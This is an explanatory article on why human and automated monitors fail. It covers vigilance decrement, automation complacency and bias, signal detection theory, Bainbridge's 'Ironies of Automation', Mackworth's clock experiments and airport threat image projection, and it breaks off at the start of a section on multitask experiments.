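# Monitoring automated systems: why human and machine monitors fail

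## What it means to monitor an automated system

Monitoring an automated system means watching a machine do a task and stepping in if it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this during hours of cruising flight, as do power station operators and drivers whose cars steer themselves on the motorway. People have turned out to be poorly suited to this work, although it looks easy because nothing happens on most days. Researchers have studied it since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines the longer they sat at their screens. Machines can take over some of the watching, but they fail too, and someone then has to detect the failure.

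### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine performs a task and a person watches it and intervenes when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, gives the example of a lift attendant. The lift doors close by themselves, but if the attendant sees a passenger about to step in, they press the "door open" button to reopen them.

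The name comes from an analogy with office work, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the human supervisor's work into a cycle of five activities: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The attendant picks a floor, presses its button, watches the doors, reopens them if necessary, and remembers next time that these doors close fast. Intervention depends on monitoring, because an attendant who does not see the passenger has no reason to reopen the doors.

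In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer senses what is happening and acts on it without waiting for the person, as an autopilot does. In a looser sense, the computer only turns raw data into a display or a simple command into detailed movements. Either way, the supervisor sees and controls the process through the computer, and may not be able to tell how much the computer is doing on its own.

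### What there is to watch

A supervisor can watch the process, the automation or the operator. In the lift, the process is the doors and the people passing through them, the automation is the circuit that closes the doors, and the operator is the attendant. In aviation, "monitoring" covers all three. *Monitoring Matters* (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2013) defines it to include observing the flight path, the modes of the automation and the other crew member, comparing them with what the pilot expects, and intervening in time.

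A case from the same guide shows why the distinction helps. In September 2007 the crew of a Boeing 737 approaching Bournemouth selected a lower speed, and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, set the engines to idle. About twenty seconds later it disconnected. A red light flashed for a minute, but neither pilot responded. The speed kept falling, as they expected after selecting a lower one, so for a while the process looked right although the automation had already failed. When the commander, who was the monitoring pilot, finished stowing a checklist and looked at the speed, it was 125 knots against a selected 135. He took control and began to climb away, but by then the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots. It pitched up to 44 degrees and stalled before the crew recovered it. They landed on the second approach.

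### How watching fails

To monitor a system successfully, a person has to look at the right thing, notice what is wrong with it, work out what that means, decide to act, and act in time. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same accident.

The first two steps are easy to confuse. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) summarises a simulator study in which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of experienced airline pilots. During a climb, the experimenters put a false indication on the flight mode annunciator, a small display of what the autopilot is doing. A third of the pilots never looked straight at it. None of the pilots reported the error, although they had been asked to report anything abnormal, so about two thirds looked at the false indication and said nothing. They may not have taken it in, or they may have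 read it without seeing that it was wrong. Eye tracking cannot show which. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it, and that people can also be aware of things they have not looked at directly.

Diagnosing a problem requires knowing what the system should be doing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, many pilots understand parts of their autoflight systems poorly, partly because training concentrates on which buttons to press. Such a pilot can read the name of a mode correctly without realizing that it is the wrong mode for the situation.

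The monitor must then decide to act, which in a crew often means speaking up. The best-known statistic on the subject comes from a 1994 study that the Foundation cites, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate "monitoring/challenging" in 31 of 37 major airline accidents involving crew error. That category combines pilots who never saw the problem with pilots who saw it and kept quiet, and the two failures need different remedies. Finally, the response can come too late, as it did at Bournemouth, where the aircraft stalled even though the commander had noticed the low speed, understood it and acted on it.

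People also get little chance to learn from their lapses when monitoring. Pilots who stop paying attention while landing by hand find out at once, but if they stop watching while the autopilot levels off, it usually levels off where it should, as the Foundation notes, and they learn nothing about the missed check.

### Three names for poor monitoring

Researchers use three terms for the ways in which monitoring goes bad, and writers outside the field often treat them as synonyms.

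The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they keep watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review, reports that the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. It also happens without automation, as it did with the wartime radar observers, who were looking for submarines by eye.

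Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than some standard requires, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. It is a pattern of checking that can be present from the first minute. The word misleadingly suggests laziness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Trust also contributes. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act according to how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual reliability.

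The phrase "some standard" makes the definition hard to apply. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so a person who checks a reliable machine at a sensible rate will still miss the occasional failure. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To show complacency, an investigator needs a standard for how often the person should have checked.

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's advice although other evidence available at the time contradicts it. Some writers use the term more broadly, including Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), who define it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system,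 which would also include complacency.

Suppose an airport screener uses a scanner that draws a box around suspicious objects, and after forty minutes she misses a knife that the scanner didn't box. If she would have spotted the same knife in her first five minutes, the vigilance decrement is a likely explanation. If she has been glancing at only one unboxed bag in ten since the start of the shift, that looks like complacency. If she assumes a bag is safe because it has no box, that is automation bias, and the same habit would lead her to pull aside a boxed bag whose image plainly shows an umbrella. In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to separate, especially in errors of omission, and the 2010 review treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both.

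### Signal detection theory

A person can miss signals for two different reasons, which complicates the vigilance decrement. The evidence may be too weak to tell a signal from a non-signal, or the person may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory is a method for separating these two reasons. It starts by counting misses, where the person fails to report a signal that is there, and false alarms, where the person reports one that is not. Reporting a signal that is there is called a hit.

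Imagine an inspector who judges a stream of readings from a machine, a few of which indicate a fault. Each reading gives the inspector some amount of evidence for a fault. Say that healthy readings average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average 2, and that both scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no rule sorts the readings perfectly. The inspector can only choose a level and report everything above it. That level is the criterion. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". An experimenter can work it out from the two observed rates:

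d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

| | Early in the watch | Later in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 1 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
| d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |

The inspector now catches one fault in two instead of five in six, but can tell faulty readings from healthy ones exactly as well as before, because only the criterion has moved. In 1,000 readings that include 100 faults, the inspector misses 50 faults instead of 16, but raises about 21 false alarms instead of 144. Total mistakes have more than halved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm, and the answer will differ between a nuclear plant and a biscuit factory.

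According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a substantial number of studies find that the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections over time, often comes from a growing reluctance to report signals. One suggested reason is that observers learn how rare signals are. They seem to become less able to detect signals only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast stream of events or a heavy load on memory. A designer can help an observer who cannot see the fault by making the signal stronger, but an observer who has grown too cautious about reporting may need a different idea of how serious a miss would be.

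The theory cannot by itself distinguish complacency from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the early inspector, with a d′ of 2, now does not look at half the readings and reports nothing for them. Hits fall to 42% and false alarms to 8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, although the inspector's eyesight has not changed. Interpreting a fall in d′ therefore requires some record of where the person's attention was.

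### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked whether monitoring automation made sense as a job. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, where the operator's remaining duty was often to check that the automatic controls were working and to call for help if they were not.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth and says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People therefore cannot do the job of watching for rare faults, and an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it instead.

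Alarms break down, and the job of noticing naturally falls to the operator. But an operator will not watch equipment closely after it has run well for a long time. Managers have traditionally tried to force attention by making operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The last part of the argument applies even to an operator who never gets tired. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than a person, but now asks a person to check it. If the computer works faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to say why it should override the computer's. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor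 "has been given an impossible task."

Automation can also hide evidence of a fault. A controller that keeps a tank at a set level will respond to a leak by letting in more liquid, so the level looks normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements like the valve's, and that their failures be obvious.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument with no experiment of its own, and parts of it are overstated. Mackworth's subjects detected roughly 10 percent fewer signals after half an hour, which is a real decline but doesn't show that effective monitoring becomes impossible. The claim that people cannot check a computer that outperforms them also applies to some kinds of checking more than others. A passenger who could never plan a flight can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain, and Bainbridge allows that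 operators can judge whether results are acceptable. Still, Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper and argued, using accidents as illustrations, that the problems it described remained unresolved.

The hardest problem to solve is that every monitor needs another monitor. An alarm makes up for a person's weaknesses, but something then has to make up for the alarm's. Bainbridge accepts that designers may need "alarms on alarms", but the second alarm can break down unnoticed just like the first. However many alarms they add, the last monitor is either a person, who is bad at watching for rare events, or a device that nobody checks.

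A chain like that may still be well worth having. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs and its monitor misses one failure in 100, a failure slips through once in 100,000 runs, as long as the two fail for unrelated reasons. Failures slip through much more often if one fault can disable both, or if the operator checks less often because the monitor is there. So the evidence has to show how much each added monitor, human or machine, catches, and how anyone would find out if it had stopped catching anything.

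## Laboratory experiments on keeping watch

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed submarines and how long their shifts should last. The misses were hard to study because nobody could count the submarines an operator failed to see. Mackworth built a task that resembled the operators' work but in which he produced every signal himself, so he could count the misses.

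Subjects watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white dial in equal jumps, one every second. Occasionally it made a jump of double length, and they had to press a key when it did. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as twelve double jumps in twenty minutes, or about one jump in a hundred. Each subject sat alone, in most versions for two hours. Subjects caught around 85 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and around 75 percent in the second. After that their performance fell only a little further.

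Mackworth found the same drop with a simulated radar screen and with a series of tones in which a few lasted longer than the rest, so it did not depend on the clock test. Broadbent (1958) reports in *Perception and Communication* that the RAF's records of submarine detections then turned out to show a similar rapid fall after the start of a watch.

Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent this decline. When two men alternated half-hour turns, performance stayed roughly level. When he telephoned subjects after an hour and asked them to do even better, they returned to full efficiency at once, but lost it again over the next half hour. Subjects who heard over a loudspeaker after each signal whether they had caught or missed it showed no decline in two hours. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also prevented the decline, while dummy pills had no effect.

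Mackworth gave some subjects a second display showing an aircraft, and told them to be especially alert and to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone. Their performance declined as much as that of subjects without these instructions. A telephone call asking for more effort did help, perhaps because the interruption mattered more than the message. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, describes a later experiment in which interruptions of only thirty seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. People also watch much better with the experimenter present. A researcher named Fraser failed to find the usual decline, suspected that this was because he had stayed in the room, and confirmed it in a second experiment.

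These recoveries were quick, which is a clue to the cause. Tired eyes do not recover because the telephone rings.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

The visibility of the signal strongly affects how much detection declines. On Mackworth's radar screen, detection declined steeply when the echo was dim but very little when it was bright. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people detected the signals at the start and on the nature of the signal.

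Signals that last longer are also easier to catch. Fraser had people watch a series of circles for an occasional larger one. They got worse over time if each circle stayed up for one second, but not if it stayed for more than two, probably because a person whose attention drifts for a moment can still catch a signal that lasts. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials on which a dangerous reading stayed until someone responded to it, and they were no slower at the end than at the beginning. But when Adams varied the brightness and duration of signals, he changed how many signals people caught overall, not how fast their performance declined. People can also miss a long signal, as the pilots at Bournemouth did when a red light flashed for a minute.

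An "event" in these experiments is anything the watcher has to inspect, whether or not it turns out to be a signal. When events come faster, people miss more signals and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. Researchers found the same effect when they kept the proportion of signals constant, so it doesn't occur simply because signals make up a smaller share of a faster stream. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that several investigators consider event rate probably the most powerful feature of the display. People also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between events as they can when the timing is regular.

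People also miss more signals when they are uncertain when or where one will appear. Baker ran an experiment with a simulated radar screen on which signals came about every two minutes, and subjects did not miss more of them as time passed. They did fidget more, which he measured with electrical contacts under the chair. When he switched to the irregular timing of the clock test, with some very long gaps, he got almost exactly Mackworth's results.

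Keeping watch also takes more effort when people have to compare what they see or hear with something in memory. A person listening for a faint tone inside a burst of noise can judge from the sound alone, which researchers call a simultaneous task. Listening for a tone slightly louder than usual is a successive task, because the person has to remember how loud the usual tone is. More frequent events, irregular timing and uncertainty about where a signal will appear all impair performance more in successive tasks.

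The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment, people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours and their performance hardly declined, though they missed many signals throughout. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task automatically, and found that their performance then held steady.

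The experiments with many sources also show that performance can be poor without declining. Elliott let his subjects read or write while they listened for faint sounds. They did not get worse over time, but throughout the session a sound had to be much louder for them to notice it than for people who were expecting one. Testing only for a decline would miss this problem.

### What declines

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers catch fewer signals because they lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter criterion.

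That year Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more cautious while their sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, found that sensitivity fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, in which subjects must choose between alternatives and so cannot hold back a report out of caution.

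Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and people have to compare each one with memory. In one of his experiments, people heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise and others for a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so all four seem to have become more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the group that listened for the louder tone at 30 sounds a minute.

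In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the data, which let them compare tasks that used different scales. On this measure the average drop was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The drop was largest when people had to compare a physical quality, such as brightness, with a remembered standard and events came quickly. In these tasks the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. Sensitivity also fell in many tasks outside Parasuraman's category, and See and colleagues concluded that watchers often lose some of their ability to tell signals from non-signals.

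Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed this in 2016, because most modern vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain the problem in *Beyond detection rate*. If people lose sensitivity, their hits fall and their false alarms rise, whereas if they become more cautious, both fall. But when people make no false alarms at the start of the watch, that number cannot fall, so a researcher can no longer tell greater caution from lost sensitivity.

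In an easier version of the earlier inspector example, faulty readings lie 4 standard deviations above healthy ones, so the true d′ is 4 throughout. Each period of the watch contains 200 healthy readings, and the inspector's criterion moves from 3 to 4.

| | Early in the watch | Later in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| False alarms expected in 200 healthy readings | 0.3 | 0.006 |
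| False alarms the experimenter is likely to count | 0 | 0 |
| Rate entered in the formula | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Measured d′ | 1 − (−2.8) = 3.8 | 0 − (−2.8) = 2.8 |

The formula does not work with a rate of zero, so experimenters commonly replace zero with a small number, here half a false alarm in 200. Because the hit rate has fallen and the false-alarm rate seems unchanged, the measured d′ drops by a quarter, even though the inspector can tell the readings apart exactly as well as before.

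Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by asking people to respond to any word that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some named creatures without four legs. These lures were as common as the targets and tempted people into false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted every response, but the apparent loss disappeared when they counted only the targets and lures, although people still grew more cautious about responding.

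Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's subjects, for example, made many false alarms, so a floor effect is unlikely to explain their result. A test with words is also very different from the fast sensory tasks in which See and colleagues found the largest losses. However, in a large 2021 study, Luna and colleagues found that sensitivity seemed to fall only among people who made almost no false alarms at the start, as the floor effect would predict.

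The choice of formula can also create a false decline. Many researchers use A′, an alternative to d′ that they can calculate even when a rate is zero. In simulations published in 2021, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles showed that A′ falls whenever people become more cautious or more liberal than a neutral observer, even if their true sensitivity stays the same. Corrections like the half alarm in the table performed better in their simulations, but they cannot help in a case like the inspector's, where the count is zero in both periods.

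Both sides of this argument had paid too little attention to lapses, moments when the watcher is not attending at all. An inspector who ignores half the readings appears to lose sensitivity, as in the earlier example. Forced choice removes the effect of caution on the result but not the effect of lapses, because people who were not looking still have to guess, and their wrong guesses look like poor sensitivity.

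Researchers can distinguish lapses from increased caution and lost sensitivity by using signals that range from barely detectable to obvious and plotting how often people report each. This produces an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. If people become more cautious, the whole curve moves towards stronger signals. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. If they lapse, it levels off below 100 percent, because people miss even obvious signals when they are not paying attention.

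In 2021, McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in a watch and found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to the data from Luna's study and found more lapses, but there was no longer good evidence of lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the changes in caution and lapses have held up in later studies of this kind. McCarley and Yamani have since reached a similar conclusion. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by the pair and their colleagues whose title reports changes in "bias, lapse rate, and guess rate, but not sensitivity".

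So the evidence now favours caution and lapses as the main causes of the decline in detections. It does not rule out a real loss of sensitivity in fast tasks that depend on memory, and Klein and Feltmate want researchers to re-examine those tasks using methods that avoid the false declines. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest a task in which most pictures stay on the screen for 800 milliseconds and one in ten stays for 1,120. People get worse at spotting the longer ones within about three minutes, so an experimenter can repeat the watch many times in one session. But people also make few false alarms in this task, so experimenters would have to encourage them to report more freely. Harry Jerison objected to that kind of remedy in 1977 because he thought that real watchkeepers rarely raise false alarms, and that a task altered to produce them might no longer test watchkeeping.

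Control room designers need a separate remedy for lapses. An operator who has stopped looking needs a signal that does not depend on looking, such as a sound.

### Why people get worse

Researchers have proposed many causes for the decrement. Four of them lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens during a watch | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Watching uses up a limited mental supply faster than the supply recovers | Harder tasks produce steeper declines, people report high effort, and rest restores performance |
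| Underload and mind wandering | A dull task fails to hold attention, which drifts to other thoughts | More engaging tasks produce smaller declines, and off-task thoughts increase as performance falls |
| Loss of control over attention | The supply stays the same, but people direct less of it to the task | Other tests of control get worse at the same time, while total capacity does not shrink |
| Adjustment to the true signal rate | People begin by expecting too many signals and correct themselves | Hits and false alarms fall together, and people who know the true rate from the start decline little |

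Helton (2015) called resource depletion arguably the predominant view among active vigilance researchers. It explains why faint signals, fast events and comparisons with memory make performance worse, and why performance declines faster when people are short of sleep. It also fits the finding that watching is hard work. In one three-hour experiment, people who only had to watch for brighter lights had raised adrenaline, as did people doing a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals.

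In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues compared this view with a rival one. Ian Robertson and colleagues had suggested in 1997 that repetitive tasks make people "mindless", so they respond out of routine and stop trying to pay attention. To encourage this, they had devised a task in which people press a key for every ordinary item and hold back when they see a rare target. Grier and colleagues reasoned that if Robertson was right, people should find this task less demanding and less stressful than an ordinary watch.

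In one experiment, 64 students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds a large dot with a smaller dot on each side flashed for a fifth of a second, and in one display out of twenty a small dot lay too far from the centre. Half the students pressed a key for the faulty displays and the other half for the good ones. Detections fell in both groups, though more steeply among the students who pressed for faults. The two groups' average workload ratings were almost identical, near the upper end of a 100-point scale and well above the ratings that other students gave to sorting cards. Both groups were also more worried and distressed afterwards than the card sorters.

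These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people make little effort during a watch, but they do not show that a resource runs out. The watchers also reported less engagement than the card sorters. Engagement on this questionnaire covers alertness, motivation and concentration, so people whose minds had wandered would be expected to score low. Only sixteen students in each group rated the workload, too few to detect a modest difference between the two versions. Forcing oneself to pay attention to something dull also takes effort.

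Mackworth's results are a bigger problem for the depletion theory. If performance declines because a supply runs out, a telephone call should not restore it, and feedback should not prevent the decline. A defender of the theory could say that people keep a reserve they use only when they have a reason to, but then their reasons explain the decline at least as well as the supply does.

The mind-wandering explanation has some direct support. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students do a ten-minute online task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. The students rated how far their attention had strayed fifteen times, on a scale from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). From the first third of the task to the last, their accuracy score fell by about 7 percent and their mind-wandering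 ratings rose by about 26 percent. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes. The researchers measured accuracy with A′, but got consistent results with d′ and the plain rate of correct responses to targets.

A correlation of that size leaves most of the differences between students unexplained, and it cannot show whether wandering thoughts caused the errors. The ratings were also low throughout, with an average of 1.6. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that increasing motivation reduces the decline, but Schwartzman and colleagues only measured motivation, by asking students at the end how motivated they had been. Students who had just done badly might well have said they were not very motivated. The more motivated students showed a smaller rise in mind wandering and more consistent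 response times, but their accuracy fell just as much.

Boredom also does not easily explain why people's performance declines faster when events speed up or signals get fainter, since both changes make the task more demanding. Some researchers have therefore proposed that people do best at a medium level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance fell under low and high mental loads but not under a medium one, though they note that researchers have not always been able to replicate the effect.

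In 2015, Thomson and colleagues combined parts of both views in the theory that people lose control over their attention. They assumed that mental capacity stays constant, that the mind wanders by default, and that people get worse at keeping it on the task as time passes. Hemmerich and colleagues report mixed evidence. In one study, people whose detections fell also tended to get worse at a separate test of control, but the correlation was small. In another, control did not decline at all. According to a related theory, people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against the other things they could be doing with their minds. This fits the effects of Mackworth's telephone call and Fraser's presence in the room, since both gave the subject a reason to keep trying. But unless researchers separately measure how much people value the task, they could attribute almost any change in performance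 to a change in that value. So far, offering rewards during a watch has improved performance only briefly.

The remaining explanation is that people report fewer signals as they learn how rare signals are, without any failure of attention. An inspector who has practised on batches with one fault in five readings will at first expect the same on a production line where only one reading in fifty is faulty. As the inspector learns the true rate, he or she will report fewer faults, and so produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this account. People typically began by reporting more signals than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the number of signals. Such learning probably accounts for a good part of the growing caution. It can hardly account for all of it, because a rest of half an hour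 restores performance and should not make anyone forget how rare the signals are. It also does not explain why people miss glaring signals.

The recent reviews attribute the decrement to several causes. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for it and that motivation, control over attention, mind wandering and the surroundings act together. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation holds some truth and that the mix differs from one situation to another. This is a reasonable reading of the experiments, but it does not yet help much in planning a watch. A researcher can use this many causes to explain nearly any result afterwards, but predicting one would require knowing how much each cause contributes in a particular task.

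### Rare targets and inserted test signals

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the watch is short. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of such rows between 2 and 36 percent. People produced more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common.

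In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested a task closer to airport security screening. They asked people to search cluttered pictures of everyday objects for a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

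Some of these misses may be mistaken key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later used harder pictures, closer to real baggage, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The group attributed most of the effect to a stricter criterion rather than poorer sensitivity, which would mean people can still recognise the target but are more reluctant to report it.

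If expectation causes the problem, making targets more common should reduce it. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag sees a message that the threat was fake, and a screener who lets it through learns of the miss. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real weapon, so most screeners would never see one in their careers. If the software adds a fake weapon to every fiftieth bag, they see weapons regularly and get the kind of feedback that kept Mackworth's subjects alert for two hours.

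Laboratory experiments support part of this. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better than people who had trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Wolfe's group also found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people catch rare ones later. Such training is likely to increase false alarms, because a screener who reports targets more readily will also open more harmless bags.

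Inserting fake threats also lets an airport measure how well its screeners are doing. It can't measure this with real weapons because nobody knows how many got through. If a screener catches 80 out of 100 fakes, the true detection rate for threats of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. Even this rough estimate takes 5,000 bags if one bag in fifty contains a fake. This partly answers the question of who monitors the last monitor, because a supervisor can notice that a screener has stopped catching threats without waiting for a disaster.

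A screener's score on fake threats may not reflect how well they detect real ones. The score covers only the weapons in the software's library, and a new type of bomb may look like none of them. Screeners may also learn to recognise fakes by some flaw in the image, which would raise their scores while real weapons still got past them. And because a fake threat disappears at the press of a button, it tests whether the screener sees the weapon but not whether anyone finds it in the bag.

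### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that the vigilance decrement may be "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. As Hemmerich and colleagues summarise the objection, people's performance declines because an experimenter has imposed a watch on them, and the effect comes more from the design of laboratory tasks than from anything in the outside world.

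Several of the results above support this view. A decline that disappears when someone enters the room or telephones looks more like a reaction to a pointless task than a limit of the human brain. Laboratory subjects also have almost nothing to lose by missing a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people inspected mammograms for cancer, where a miss could be fatal, and their sensitivity did not fall with time. Laboratory tasks are not much like the jobs they represent, either. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments and looked for them in published studies of driving. On average, normal driving tasks definitely had only 36 percent of these features.

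Hemmerich and colleagues point to evidence that people also get worse at watching outside the laboratory, from studies of drivers supervising automated cars and of surveillance and military monitoring. In one military study, soldiers spent three hours standing in a foxhole position and firing a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, and they took longer to spot the silhouettes as time went on. But this was still an exercise, and the soldiers were not under fire. The RAF's records are stronger evidence because they came from real patrols and predate the first vigilance tasks, though they are not conclusive either. Detections could have fallen during a flight for other reasons, such as where the aircraft was at each stage, and the records could not include submarines that nobody saw.

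This evidence makes it unlikely that the decrement exists only in laboratories. It does not refute Hancock's other suggestion, that being made to keep watch causes the decrement, because the radar operators and the soldiers were also watching under orders. But an operator whose job is to watch an automated plant is in the same position. If being made to watch something uneventful causes the decrement, the laboratory experiments reproduced the relevant part of that job.

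Treating the decrement as a fixed human limit goes to the opposite extreme, and Mackworth's own results contradict it as a general rule. His subjects kept up their performance for two hours when they received feedback, and Broadbent notes that people who made few mistakes at the start declined little in any case. Yet Shalev concludes from Mackworth's work that "maintaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity", much as Bainbridge called effective watching impossible. Shalev's claim is more plausible if it means that nobody catches everything, but that has little to do with long periods, because Mackworth's subjects missed about one signal in seven in the first half hour.

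The best remedy, telling people when they have missed a signal, is hard to use outside the laboratory. Mackworth could do it over a loudspeaker only because he knew when every signal occurred. Operators watching for real faults cannot get this feedback, since a device that could reliably detect every missed fault could have raised the alarm in the first place. Unless someone inserts test signals, operators mostly have to watch without knowing how well they are doing.

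## Experiments on people supervising automation

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who had one job and had to find every signal themselves, people who supervise automation usually have other work, and the machine deals with most faults before they need to. In the late 1980s researchers began to test what people miss in these conditions. One of the first experiments found little sign of what the researchers expected, which was that people would rely on the machine and miss whatever it missed.

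### A warning aid on a radar screen

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a block of text showing its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could find only by comparing the numbers. Half the students had a computer aid that flagged these pairs in a corner of the screen. Thackray and Touchstone warned them that the aid would miss a few. It missed two in each session, one about a quarter of an hour after the start and one near the end.

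The 20 aided students had 40 chances in total to catch a conflict that the aid had missed, and they caught 35. The students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. When the aid worked, students took about 7 seconds to find a pair that it announced, while those without it took 20 seconds on average in the first hour and 30 in the second.

Forty chances in each group are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points. The students also had 90 seconds to notice each conflict, enough time for even a slow watcher. At the aid's first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds on average, while the unaided students took 14. With a 20-second deadline, some of those responses would have counted as misses.

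By the second failure the gap had almost closed, at 26 seconds against 24, partly because the unaided students had slowed down. The aided students had also seen the aid fail by then, since all of them caught the first failure. The second failure always came late, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of having seen the aid fail. The Xs probably helped too, because they appeared in place of the altitude, and students looking for them had to scan the same numbers that revealed a conflict.

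### Three tasks at once

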